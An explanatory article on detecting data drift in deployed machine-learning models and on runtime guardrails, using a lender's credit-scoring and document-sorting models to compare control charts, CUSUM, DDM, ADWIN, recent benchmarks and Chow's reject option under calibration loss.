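# Data drift detection and runtime guardrails for deployed machine-learning models

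## Drift, guardrails and operational risk defined

Data drift detection means checking whether the data reaching a deployed machine-learning model still resemble its training data. Runtime guardrails are checks and limits that can stop or alter what a model does while it is running. Both exist because the world keeps changing after training ends. A model is a function whose parameters a learning procedure has fitted to past cases, and it keeps applying the relations found in those cases until somebody retrains, replaces or stops it. Ordinary software often fails with an error message or an outage. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and practitioner sources, describes how a machine-learning system can instead stay available and return valid-looking answers while its predictions get worse.

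### A lender's model

For example, a lender's model might score 10,000 loan applications a month. X stands for the inputs on an application, such as income, debts and past payments. Y stands for the outcome, default or repayment, which the lender learns only after 12 months. Machine-learning researchers call this outcome the label. P(X) describes how common each kind of applicant is, and P(Y) how common each outcome is. P(Y|X) is the probability of default given what the application shows, which the model estimates. P(X|Y) describes how common each kind of applicant is among those who later default, or among those who later repay.

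To keep the arithmetic simple, the model in this example relies on a single informative input, whether the applicant missed a payment on another debt in the past year. During the period covered by the training data, 400 of every 10,000 applicants defaulted. Of those 400, 200 had missed a payment, as had 960 of the 9,600 who repaid. Since 200 of the 1,160 applicants with a missed payment defaulted, the model gives this group a default risk of 17.2%. It gives everyone else a risk of 2.3%.

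These counts treat every applicant as though the lender had approved the loan. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) point out in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* that real lenders keep every applicant's data but learn the outcome only for the people they approved. In credit scoring, the resulting problem is called reject inference.

### Data drift, label shift and concept drift

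Data drift is a change over time in P(X). Suppose the lender launches a phone app, and applications by phone jump from 2,000 a month to 7,000. If the channel has no bearing on repayment, the model's accuracy will not change, even though comparing new inputs with old ones would show a large difference. *Scaling ML Products At Startups* (2023), a practitioner's guide, likewise says that a change in the process that generates the data does not necessarily affect business metrics or the model's own headline metrics. The guide adds that monitoring general properties of the inputs had not been especially useful for finding errors, though it still recommends doing so as data hygiene.

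Now suppose that more people with a missed payment apply, 1,320 a month instead of 1,160, each with the same risk as before. Expected defaults rise from 400 to 424. The applicants are somewhat riskier as a group, but the model's two estimates are still right. Researchers call this covariate shift, meaning that P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. It can still cause errors, because a model only approximates P(Y|X), and the approximation is usually best where training cases were plentiful. Errors can therefore grow when applicants move into a range that the training data barely covered. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives the example of wages rising across an economy, which may slowly cause an old model that rates people by income to fail.

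Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays as it was. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, take their motivation from medicine, where diseases cause symptoms: a disease can become more common without its symptoms changing. For the lender, imagine a broker who starts sending in more applicants who will default, and who on paper resemble the defaulters of earlier years. Defaults double to 800. Half of those 800 have a missed payment, as does a tenth of the 9,200 repayers, which again makes 1,320 applications. Bayes' rule,

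P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y) / P(X),

now puts the default risk of an applicant with a missed payment at 400/1,320, or 30.3%, and the model still gives 17.2%. A stable P(X|Y) thus does not guarantee a stable P(Y|X), as *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) also notes.

This case has the same inputs as the covariate-shift case, 1,320 missed payments in 10,000 applications, but one month's applicants produce 800 defaults and the other's produce 424. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) makes the general point that, under its assumptions, the data alone are not enough to tell label shift from covariate shift. An analyst also needs to know how the data arise. Moreno-Torres and colleagues build this knowledge into their definition, which limits label shift to problems where the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms.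 A future default does not cause a missed payment last year, so label shift is a convenient approximation for a lender.

Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X). Suppose rents and energy bills rise enough to double every applicant's risk of default. The application forms do not record rent or energy bills, so they look the same as a year ago, with 1,160 missed payments in 10,000, but defaults among each month's applicants rise from 400 to 800. The model scores another 120,000 applications with the old estimates before the first of these loans reach 12 months. There is a formal proof that no test on inputs alone can detect concept drift when the distribution of inputs stays the same.

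| Case | Applications with a missed payment | Defaults after 12 months | True risk with a missed payment (model: 17.2%) | True risk without one (model: 2.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training period | 1,160 | 400 | 17.2% | 2.3% |
| Data drift only | 1,320 | 424 | 17.2% | 2.3% |
| Label shift | 1,320 | 800 | 30.3% | 4.6% |
| Concept drift | 1,160 | 800 | 34.5% | 4.5% |

Researchers use these names loosely. In *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013) count any change in the joint distribution of X and Y as concept drift and reserve "real concept drift" for a change in P(Y|X), whether or not P(X) also changes. For problems like the lender's, Moreno-Torres and colleagues require P(X) to stay fixed for such a change to count. They set aside the case in which both change because they considered it rarer and impossible to solve. Gama and colleagues expect that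 all the types may occur at once. That seems the safer expectation for a lender in a recession, when different people apply and the same people repay differently.

### Data faults and single odd inputs

In every case so far, the applicants or their circumstances changed. A data fault is instead a change in how a system records them. *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the proceedings of an Upper Rhine symposium, gives the example of a software release after which a client system sends amounts in cents instead of euros. A broken feed can be harder to spot. If the lender's connection to the credit bureau fails for half of all applicants and the software fills the gap with "no missed payment", the recorded number of applicants with a missed payment drops from 1,160 to 580. The same 400 people default, but the group recorded as having no missed payment now includes 580 riskier applicants, and its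 default rate is 3.2% where the model predicts 2.3%. Anyone working from the recorded data would wrongly diagnose data drift at once and concept drift a year later.

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, tested how much misdiagnosing the cause of a shift distorts estimates of a model's performance. Their model predicted which customers of a music-streaming service would stop renewing. They estimated its F1 score (a measure of classification quality between 0 and 1) without current labels, by reweighting old labelled cases to match the new inputs. That method assumes a real change in the population. When users really had become less active, its estimate was off by 0.01 on average, against 0.12 for assuming that nothing had changed. When the researchers instead set the activity figures of a random half of the rows to zero,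 imitating a failed table join, reweighting was off by 0.16 and the assumption of no change by only 0.09. A method that assumes only the records have changed was off by 0.05 on the failed join and 0.41 on the real change in behaviour. These shifts were simulated on one dataset, but the reversal in which method was more accurate is large.

The remedies also differ. *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (2021) argues that retraining can fix a slow shift, whereas silent pipeline errors need an engineer immediately. If the lender retrained on its broken feed, the next model would learn the fault and be wrong again when the feed recovered. Older literature does not always separate drift from data faults in this way. Gama and colleagues illustrate sudden drift with a replacement sensor that has a different calibration, which is a data fault under the distinction used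 here.

Faults do not always hurt the model either, and the size of a change in the data is a poor guide to its harm, whatever the source. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (2023) reports that a model at Meta may use tens of thousands of inputs and that engineering bugs almost always corrupt some of them, but that losing an unimportant input usually has little effect on accuracy. Leest and colleagues add that a whole group of missing columns might matter little, while a short lag in another input does substantial damage.

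An out-of-distribution input is a single case unlike those in the training data, such as an application that states a monthly income of €2 million. Gama and colleagues separate such one-off deviations from drift because the model doesn't need to be adapted to them, although the system may well need to refuse to score the application. Drift can also happen without any unusual cases. For example, each of the 1,320 applicants with a missed payment is ordinary, and only their number is new.

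### False alarms, missed changes and delay

A drift detector compares new data, or the model's recent errors, with a reference sample of earlier data, and it raises an alarm when the two differ by more than chance would explain. Even if nothing about the applicants changes, the monthly count of missed payments varies around 1,160 with a standard deviation of about 32. The lender has to choose how large a difference should trigger an alarm, and that one choice determines the rate of false alarms, the rate of missed changes and the detection delay. A false alarm is an alarm raised when the monitored distribution has not changed. A missed change is a real change that ends, or does its damage, before any alarm. Detection delay is the time, or the number of cases, between the start of a change and the alarm.

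Suppose the lender monitors 40 inputs that behave like this one, and the true average of one slowly rises from 1,160 to 1,220. With the usual normal approximation, two common thresholds compare as follows.

| Alarm when the count is off by more than | False alarms across 40 inputs | Average delay for the rise to 1,220 | Chance of missing the rise if it lasts three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations (64 applications) | about 2 a month | 2.2 months | 17% |
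| 3 standard deviations (96 applications) | about 1 in 9 months | 7.4 months | 65% |

The stricter threshold prevents nearly all the false alarms but more than triples the delay. Gama and colleagues say that an adaptive system should detect drift as soon as possible while remaining robust to noise, but with a fixed amount of data, improving one worsens the other. More data makes this trade-off less severe. A comparison over three months, with 30,000 applications, detects smaller changes at the same rate of false alarms, but the lender must wait three months to make it.

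How quickly a detector catches drift also depends on the shape of the change. Gama and colleagues distinguish sudden changes from incremental ones that pass through many intermediate stages, and note that old patterns can return. A jump in missed payments to 1,320 would trip even the stricter threshold in the first month about 97 times in 100, while a rise of ten applications a month would stay within the noise for most of a year. A detector that monitors defaults instead of inputs, the only kind that could catch the concept drift described above, has a delay of at least 12 months, whatever its threshold.

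### Guardrails

A guardrail is a check or limit outside the model that can intervene while the model runs. An input guardrail examines an application before the model scores it, an output guardrail examines the score or recommended loan, and an action guardrail sits between the decision and the payment. Guardrails can block, change, delay or escalate. The lender's form might block an application with a stated income of €2 million a month until the applicant corrects it. A cap might change a recommended loan of €60,000 to €20,000. The payment system might delay a payout for a day when several applications name the same bank account, and a score close to the cut-off might escalate the case to a human underwriter. If the lender stops the model, it needs a fallback, such as an earlier model version, a simple points table or its own staff.

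A drift detector can raise an alarm that this month's applications differ from the reference sample, but the model goes on approving loans until a person or another mechanism acts on the alarm. A guardrail intervenes in individual cases, but one that checks each application separately cannot detect a change across applications and would let all 1,320 ordinary applicants through. *Enhancing software product lines with machine learning components* (2025) separates the two functions in its specification for a monitoring component, which lists drift-detection thresholds and intervention strategies under different headings. Often a person links detection to intervention. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* recommends that validation alerts go to the engineers on call, who can then block a new model version from going into production. Across their 94 sources, Naveed and colleagues found that detection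 was largely automated, while investigation and response still involved people to a substantial degree.

Detectors and guardrails also do different kinds of harm when they are wrong. A false alarm from a detector may take an analyst a morning to investigate, whereas a lending guardrail that blocks wrongly turns away a customer who would have repaid, and does so every time the same circumstances recur. An operator can therefore make a detector more sensitive than an automatic block. How well either works in practice is poorly documented. Of the 78 sources in the review that presented a monitoring approach or tool, 45 offered no formal evaluation and only nine evaluated it in live production.

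### Operational risk

Banks classed losses of this kind as operational risk before they had machine-learning models. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Definitions and application*, a chapter of the international standards for bank capital, defines operational risk as the risk of loss from "inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems or from external events". The definition includes legal risk, such as fines, penalties and private settlements, and excludes strategic and reputational risk. The Bank for International Settlements' *Principles for Sound Management of Operational Risk (PSMOR)* (2023) describes operational risk as inherent in all banking products, activities, processes and systems, which includes scoring models whether or not they are called artificial intelligence.

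Only some of the losses that follow drift are operational. When borrowers default because the economy has worsened, the bank records a credit loss, which is a separate category. The operational part comes from failures in the bank's own processes and systems, for instance if nobody reviewed the model's estimates after the first defaults. If the drifting model wrongly refuses applicants and a supervisor fines the bank, the fine counts as operational risk. The definition excludes losses from customers who leave because they have lost confidence in the bank. Supervisors have also issued separate guidance on model risk, the risk of adverse consequences from decisions based on a model's output.

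The broken credit-bureau feed is a clearer case because a system failed. Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk exceeds 10%. With the feed intact, it refuses all 1,160 applicants with a missed payment. With the feed half broken, it lends to 580 of them each month, and 100 of those default. At a loss of €5,000 per default, each month of the fault costs the lender €500,000, which it discovers a year later. A monthly drift detector would detect the fall from 1,160 to 580, but only after the month's loans had gone out. An input guardrail that holds every application for which the bureau returned no answer would have stopped the first of these loans.

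## Watching a model's errors over time, from the 1920s to the 2010s

Factory engineers dealt with false alarms and detection delay long before anyone deployed a machine-learning model. In the 1920s, Walter Shewhart of Bell Labs invented the control chart, which plots a measurement from a production line over time, with a centre line at the normal level and a control limit on either side. When a point falls outside the limits, engineers look for a cause. An operator can monitor a model the same way by plotting its error rate.

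### Control charts and CUSUM

Outcomes for the lender's default model take a year to arrive, so a document-sorting model makes an easier first example. Suppose the lender uses one to sort incoming documents into types such as payslips and bank statements, and clerks check 400 of its decisions every week. The model normally gets 5% wrong. With 400 checks, chance alone gives the weekly error rate a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points, so the usual upper limit, three standard deviations above the normal rate, is 8.3%.

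SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a software vendor's guide, gives an average of one false alarm every 370 observations for normally distributed measurements with limits on both sides. The first false alarm can come much sooner, with about a 24% chance of one within the first 100 observations.

A Shewhart chart detects large jumps well. If the document model's error rose to 12%, the first week's figure would exceed the limit about 99 times in 100. A rise to 7% is harder to detect, because most weeks would still be below the 8.3% limit, and the chart would take about seven weeks on average to raise an alarm. Lecture slides from the University of the Aegean attribute this weakness to testing each point separately, which leaves out useful information from the recent past. Several weeks in a row at 7% are much stronger evidence of a rise than one week.

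E. S. Page, a statistician at Cambridge, published a way to add up that evidence in 1954. His cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − μ₀ − k), with an alarm when S_t exceeds h.

Here x_t is this week's error rate, μ₀ is the normal rate, and k is an allowance subtracted each week so that small random excesses do not build up. The total starts at zero. If μ₀ = 5%, k = 1 point and h = 4 points, and the error rate rises to 7%, each week adds 7 − 5 − 1 = 1 point. The total goes 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and first exceeds h in week 5, which triggers the alarm. Taking the maximum with zero prevents a long run of good weeks from pushing the total far below zero, since a later deterioration would then have to bring it back to zero first.

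With realistic noise in the weekly figures, this CUSUM still takes about five weeks on average to detect the rise to 7%, two weeks fewer than the Shewhart chart. It also raises fewer false alarms, roughly one every several decades, compared with one every nine years for the upper Shewhart limit. However, it is slower to detect large jumps. After a rise to 12%, it would raise an alarm in the first week about 88% of the time, compared with 99% for the Shewhart chart.

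Documentation from SAS, a statistics software company, describes how an operator can choose k and h to give the desired average run lengths on target and after a shift of a given size. The average run length is the average number of samples before an alarm, so it should be long on target and short after a shift. Kao's *Comparison of Several Procedures for Process Control* used this measure to compare Shewhart charts, CUSUM charts and a ranking method, after setting all of them to the same average run length for a machine in good order. Otherwise, a chart could seem to detect shifts faster only because it raises alarms more often.

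CUSUM requires the normal error rate, μ₀, in advance. The Page–Hinkley test replaces μ₀ with the average of all observations so far, adds up the deviations from it, and raises an alarm when the sum has climbed more than a set amount above its lowest point. This makes the test convenient for a new model with no track record, but a slow deterioration also raises the average, which makes it harder to detect.

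### DDM and EDDM

By the early 2000s, researchers were training models on data streams, where cases arrive one after another and the model keeps learning. Some of these systems relearned from a fixed window of recent cases whether or not anything had changed. In 2004, Gama, Medas and colleagues proposed the Drift Detection Method (DDM) in *Learning with Drift Detection*. DDM monitors the model's error rate against control limits, and the model relearns only after an alarm.

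1. After each case i, it computes the error rate so far, p_i, and its standard deviation, s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i).
2. It remembers the values p_min and s_min from the moment when p_i + s_i was lowest.
3. When p_i + s_i reaches p_min + 2s_min, it issues a warning and starts storing cases.
4. When p_i + s_i reaches p_min + 3s_min, it declares drift, and the system trains a new model on the cases stored since the warning.

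If the error falls again after a warning, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm and leaves the model alone.

Suppose the document model's error has been 5% over 10,000 checked documents. Then s_min is 0.22 points, the warning level is 5.44% and the drift level is 5.65%. If the error rises to 7% and the mistakes are evenly spaced, the warning comes after about 1,300 more documents and the alarm after about 2,900, or seven weeks. The new model can then learn from the roughly 1,600 documents checked between the warning and the alarm.

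The longer the model has been stable, the longer the delay, because p_i averages over everything since the last reset, so earlier good results dilute recent bad ones. After 40,000 documents at a 5% error rate, the same rise takes about 5,000 documents to trigger an alarm.

Gama, Medas and colleagues tested DDM on eight artificial datasets in which the rule changed at known points, 1,000 cases apart. On one called STAGGER, where the model has to learn which combinations of size, colour and shape belong to a class, a neural network's final error was 35.1% without detection and 0.2% with it, and a decision tree's was 26.5% without and 1.6% with. The gains were smaller on the one dataset with gradual drift, where the neural network's error fell only from 23.3% to 22.5%, although the decision tree's fell from 20.5% to 10.9%. A perceptron, the simplest of the three learners, barely benefited on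 most datasets.

They also used 45,312 half-hourly records from the electricity market in New South Wales, where nobody knew when drift had occurred. To see how low the error could go, they tried more than 130 starting dates for the training data and kept the one with the lowest error on the test data, which a real operator could not do. DDM's choice of training data matched that result when predicting the last day, with an error of 10.4%. Training on all the data gave 18.7%, and training on the last year gave 12.5%. On census data from a single point in time, where the rule should be stable, DDM never raised an alarm when used with a decision tree. The researchers took this as evidence that DDM is robust to false alarms, though it came from only one dataset.

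The Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM) followed in 2006 and was meant to catch gradual drift sooner. It tracks the number of cases between one error and the next, which averages 20 at an error rate of 5% and about 14 at 7%. EDDM adds two standard deviations to the average gap, records the highest value this sum has reached, and signals drift when the current value falls below 90% of that maximum. But gaps between errors vary a lot. After 30 errors, the standard deviation of the average gap is still about 18% of the average, so an early run of long gaps can set a maximum from which a 10% fall is common even without drift.

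### ADWIN

DDM compares a model's current error rate with its lowest past error rate. *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduced ADWIN, which uses the data to determine how much of the past to keep, so the operator doesn't have to guess in advance how fast the world will change. ADWIN adds each new result to a window of recent results, then considers every way of splitting the window into an older part with n₀ cases and a newer part with n₁. If the average error in the two parts differs by at least a threshold, ε_cut, ADWIN drops cases from the old end of the window and tests again. While nothing changes, the window keeps growing and the estimate of the error rate gets more precise.

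The simple version of the threshold is

ε_cut = √( ln(4n/δ) / (2m) ), where n = n₀ + n₁ and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁.

The parameter δ limits the chance of a false alarm at each check. The formula divides δ by n because a window of 1,000 cases can be split in nearly 1,000 places, and any of those splits could show a large difference by chance. For two halves of 500 cases and δ = 0.05, m is 250 and ln(80,000) is about 11.3, so ε_cut = √(11.3/500) = 0.15. If the older half had an error of 5%, the error in the newer half would have to reach 20% before ADWIN cut the window.

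That is very insensitive, mainly because the simple bound has to hold for any results between 0 and 1, including those that vary as much as possible, as with a model that is wrong half the time. A model with an error of 5% gives much steadier results: the variance of a single result is 0.0475 instead of 0.25. The version that practitioners use therefore includes the variance σ² observed in the window, along with a milder correction for the number of splits:

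ε_cut = √( 2σ²L/m ) + 2L/(3m), where L = ln(2 ln(n)/δ).

With the same two halves and an older error of 5%, the variance-based bound detects a change once the newer error reaches about 12.5%, half the difference that the simple bound required. To detect a rise from 5% to 7%, the simple bound would need about 39,000 cases in each half, and the variance-based bound about 4,100. The variance-based bound has a weaker guarantee because it relies on a normal approximation, which improves as the window grows.

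A long stable history helps ADWIN but hurts DDM. With 40,000 documents at 5% error already in the window, the variance-based version of ADWIN needs about 1,900 documents at 7% to detect the rise, or just under five weeks. That is about as fast as the CUSUM above, even though the CUSUM was given the normal error rate and tuned for a two-point rise.

Checking every split after every case would be slow, so Bifet and Gavaldà also developed ADWIN2, which saves time and memory by storing summaries of blocks of cases and testing only the splits between blocks. The limit set by δ applies to each check, not to the whole life of the model, during which ADWIN may make millions of checks. Sequential tests that researchers applied to deployed models after 2021 can limit the probability of a false detection over the model's lifetime. ADWIN's guarantee also does not make it the most accurate detector in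 practice. Pears and Sakthithasan later reported that their own method, which compares random samples of the stream, had a lower false detection rate than ADWIN and a competitive true detection rate.

### When labels arrive late

All these detectors need labels because they start from a list of right and wrong predictions. Gama, Medas and colleagues explicitly assume that the environment provides feedback after the system makes a decision. ADWIN accepts any stream of numbers within a known range, including a model's inputs, but like DDM, it needs labels to monitor errors. For the document model, clerks supply the labels within a week.

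The waiting time for labels adds to a detector's own delay. Oda (2026) measured this in *What Changed?* for his own monitor, which compares a recent window of labelled cases with an earlier one. The monitor detected a change in P(Y|X) after 1,300 cases when labels were immediate, 2,300 when they came 1,000 cases late, and 3,300 when they came 2,000 cases late.

For the lender's default model, that wait is a year. In the concept-drift case, where every applicant's risk doubles, defaults among the 8,840 applicants approved each month rise from 200 to 400. A control chart on monthly defaults would catch this in the first month of affected outcomes, since chance moves the count by only about 14. By then the lender has made another year of loans, with 2,400 more defaults than it expected. At €5,000 each, these cost €12 million, and a faster detector would save almost none of it. With correct estimates,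 the lender would not have rejected all these borrowers, because their true risk of 4.5% is still under its 10% cut-off, but it could have charged for the risk or lent less.

DDM's remedy also works less well for this lender, because it trains the new model on the cases between the warning and the alarm, which are all at least a year old. The lender learns outcomes only for people it approved, so a detector that monitors errors cannot detect mistaken refusals.

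### Detectors at equal false-alarm rates

Oda's preprint also tests the older detectors the way Kao compared factory charts. He generated four kinds of stream, each 20,000 cases long, and ran each kind ten times with different random seeds. Any change came at case 10,000. In the SEA streams the threshold between two classes moves, and in the STAGGER streams a new classification rule replaces the old one. In the third kind only P(X) changes, and in the fourth nothing changes. The detectors monitored the errors of a logistic model that kept learning from each case.

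At their default settings, EDDM raised false alarms in every run, DDM in 65% of runs, ADWIN in 18% and Page–Hinkley in 13%. On the streams where nothing changed, DDM raised false alarms in 80% of runs, though it had raised none on the census data. This is probably partly because DDM compares the current error with the lowest so far after every case, so a long stream gives it thousands of chances to raise a false alarm. ADWIN raised fewer false alarms but missed the change in 60% of the SEA runs.

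Oda then tried to tune each detector to give no false alarms on separate stationary streams. No setting he tested achieved this for DDM or EDDM. Page–Hinkley achieved it only at a threshold that missed every SEA change, and ADWIN still missed 60% of them. His own monitor gave no false alarms in 40 runs and detected the change in all 30 runs that had one, with delays of 500 to 1,650 cases. At default settings, DDM's delays were 21 to 660 cases and Page–Hinkley's were 90 to 690.

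These results call for some caution because Oda designed both the streams and the winning monitor, and did only ten runs of each kind. He calculated that zero false alarms in 40 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. Zero is also a stricter target than most operators need. A lender that can tolerate one unnecessary investigation a year might find Page–Hinkley more useful than this test suggests. The DDM result is harder to dismiss, since changing DDM's settings did not solve the problem.

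The test also shows that an error alarm is not always a good reason to retrain. Even after adjustment, the error-monitoring detectors raised alarms on the streams where only P(X) had changed. In a further experiment, Oda retrained the model on 2,000 labelled cases after each alarm from his own monitor. On the STAGGER streams, accuracy was 60.4% without retraining and 86.2% with it. On the streams where only P(X) had changed, accuracy was 89.4% without retraining and 89.6% with it, so the labels brought almost no benefit.

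### Two benchmarks and how they count alarms

Comparing detectors requires deciding which alarms are correct. An alarm 100 cases after a change is clearly a detection and one 50,000 cases later clearly isn't, but there is no natural cutoff between them. A detector may also raise several alarms about the same change. Two research groups proposed rules for judging alarms in 2026, and their rules treat repeated alarms differently.

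*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) opens a fixed-length window when a change begins. It counts the first alarm in the window as a true detection, leaves later alarms in that window out of the score as repeated alarms, and counts any alarm outside a window as false. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) also uses a window, which for a gradual change stays open until a set number of cases after the change is complete. But it counts every alarm inside the window as correct, both in precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and in recall, the share of changes detected. It adds a separate measure, episode recall, that counts each change once.

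Suppose a stream contains four changes. A detector catches three of them, raises five more alarms inside the same windows, and raises two alarms when nothing has changed.

| Treatment of the five repeated alarms | Correct alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as false | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| Leave them out (Iovine and colleagues) | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| Count them as correct (Cerqueira and colleagues) | 8 of 10 | 80% |

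The summary scores differ even more. Iovine and colleagues multiply the share of changes detected, the share of non-repeated alarms that are correct, and one minus the average delay as a fraction of the window. If the average delay is 30% of the window, the detector in the example scores 0.75 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.32. Cerqueira and colleagues mainly report F1, which combines precision and recall. By their definitions, recall here is 8/9 and F1 is 0.84, although the detector missed one change in four. Both scores run from 0 to 1, but they can't be compared with each other. Oddly, the product is zero for a detector that catches every change exactly at the end of the window, the same as for one that catches nothing.

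Cerqueira and colleagues tested 14 detectors on seven real datasets, including forest cover, weather and the New South Wales electricity records. Real data do not come with known change points, so they shuffled each dataset to remove any existing drift and then introduced a change at a random place between 50% and 80% of the way through. They used four kinds of change, in sudden and gradual versions, with 50 trials for each combination of dataset and change. A detection counted only if it came within a set number of cases after the change, from 500 to 2,500 depending on the dataset. For each dataset, they chose the detectors' settings using the other six, so that no detector was tuned on the data used to judge it.

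The average F1 scores for sudden changes were low for most detectors that watch errors.

| Detector | One class relabelled as another | One class becomes rarer | Inputs reordered | High values of one input removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page–Hinkley | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| CUSUM | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| DDM | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| ADWIN | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| STEPD | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
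| SEED | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.24 |

STEPD, from 2007, compares the model's accuracy on the latest cases with its accuracy on earlier ones. SEED, from 2014, compares older and newer parts of a window, as ADWIN does. These two were the most consistent detectors, but even SEED reached only 0.37 when one class took another's label, the clearest case of concept drift in the test. One method that uses a moving average of errors detected 97% to 100% of changes, but only 5% to 8% of its alarms were correct. Most detectors had more difficulty with gradual changes, and 23% of SEED's alarms were correct when the relabelling was gradual.

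These detectors might have an easier task with a deployed model that stays fixed. The model in this test kept learning after each change, so its errors could rise and fall again before a slow detector reacted, whereas a fixed model's errors stay high. In other ways, the test probably makes the detectors look better than they would in real use. The model received each label immediately, which Cerqueira and colleagues acknowledge often doesn't happen in practice, and shuffling removed seasonal patterns that could cause false alarms in a real stream.

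Iovine and colleagues found that the choice of model can matter as much as the choice of detector. On one artificial stream with gradual changes, DDM averaged 238,456 cases between false alarms when it monitored a naive Bayes classifier and 1,408 when it monitored a decision tree. Cerqueira and colleagues report a similar case, although they conclude that detectors rank largely the same across models. On the electricity data with swapped labels, Page–Hinkley scored between 0.00 and 0.06 with four of the five models and 0.78 with the fifth, level with STEPD.

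Iovine and colleagues had all ten detectors monitor the same simple classifier, to separate the detectors' performance from the model's. The classifier divides the range of inputs into a grid, counts the classes among the latest W cases in each cell, and predicts the most common one. After a sudden change, W new cases replace all the old ones, so the researchers also used W as the length of the detection window. They ran nine versions of this classifier on 16 datasets, with every detector at its default settings. ADWIN detected the most changes but was prone to false alarms. Page–Hinkley and DDM raised few false alarms but were slow. No detector was best on every measure, and as in the other benchmark, gradual changes were harder to detect.

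The same method can look cautious or unreliable depending on the test. DDM raises few false alarms in Iovine and colleagues' test but raises them in most of Oda's runs. Page–Hinkley has competitive overall scores in the first test but ranks near the bottom in Cerqueira and colleagues' test, even after tuning. The three studies used different models, settings, streams and scoring rules, and none of them shows how a detector would perform on the lender's documents. The lender could find out by replaying its own model's past errors, adding artificial changes of the size it worries about, and setting every detector to the same false-alarm rate before comparing their detection delays.

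## Limits, human review and fallback systems, from 1970 to the 2010s

Error detectors need many labelled cases before they raise an alarm, but a guardrail has to act on a single case, before anyone knows whether the model is right. One simple guardrail, which researchers call a reject option, lets the model decline to answer and pass the case to a person.

### Chow's reject option

A system that rejects more cases makes fewer errors, but somebody has to handle the rejected cases, including some that the system would have got right. Chow worked out the best trade-off in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Set the cost of an error at 1 and the cost of a human review at c. If the model's most likely answer has probability p of being right, automating the case has an expected cost of 1 − p. Automation is therefore worthwhile when

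1 − p ≤ c, or p ≥ 1 − c.

If a review costs a tenth as much as an error, the system should automate only when the probability that its prediction is correct is at least 0.9. Suppose a document misfiled by the lender's document-sorting model costs €10 to correct and a clerk's check costs €1. A document classified with probability 0.95 has an expected error cost of €0.50, so it should go through automatically. At 0.80 the expected cost is €2, so a clerk should check it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that applying the rule doesn't require the exact probability, only whether it is above the threshold.

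In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish two reasons to reject a case. In ambiguity rejection, the model can't determine the right answer from the inputs. For example, a badly cropped page might be a payslip or a pension statement, and more training data will not necessarily help. In novelty rejection, the case is an out-of-distribution input, such as a document in a new language.

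Chow's rule deals with ambiguous cases, but a model can also assign a high probability to its prediction for a case unlike any in its training data. A separate filter can catch some of these cases by comparing each input with that data. The filter works with any model, but it often rejects the wrong cases because it ignores the model's output.

### Why drift defeats the reject option

The rule works only if the model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the documents classified with probability 0.95 are classified correctly. Suppose a bank redesigns its statements, and the model still gives them an average probability of 0.95 but now gets only 80% right. Each statement then costs an expected €2 in corrections, twice the price of a clerk's check, but the system keeps automating them because 0.95 is above the threshold.

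Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured how calibration changes under shift on image, text and online advertising data. They distorted the larger image datasets in 16 ways, each at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration both worsened as the shift grew, whichever method they used to estimate uncertainty. Temperature scaling, a common correction, adjusts all of a model's probabilities with one number fitted to held-out data. It worked well on data like the training data but poorly under larger shifts.

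Their advertising data are the closest to a lender's, with 37 million examples and 39 numerical and categorical inputs for each. When the researchers randomly replaced some of the categories, the probabilities were less accurate with temperature scaling than without it. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks worked best in most tests, and five networks gave most of the benefit. But this method also got worse as the shift grew.

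Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested whether rejecting uncertain cases still helps under shift. They used 16 image encoders, each with a simple classifier on top, to label satellite and aerial pictures. Average accuracy was 84% on clean images, 34% under medium simulated cloud and 15% under the heaviest. Almost every model became overconfident. On clean images, setting aside the least confident 10% of cases made the remaining answers more accurate, but this gain shrank to about zero as the corruption increased.

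That result is partly arithmetic, because when 85% of answers are wrong, setting aside a tenth of the cases raises accuracy by less than two points even if all of them are errors. But confidence also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. On a measure where zero is the best possible ranking, the average rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 under medium cloud. It also rose from 0.045 to 0.148 as motion blur increased, a milder corruption that left accuracy at 47% even at its strongest.

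Temperature scaling made almost no difference under medium cloud. A classifier based on Gaussian processes roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled the calibration error on clean images. The corruptions were synthetic and some were extreme, so these effects may differ in size on a lender's documents, but their direction probably carries over, since Ovadia and colleagues found the same pattern on very different data.

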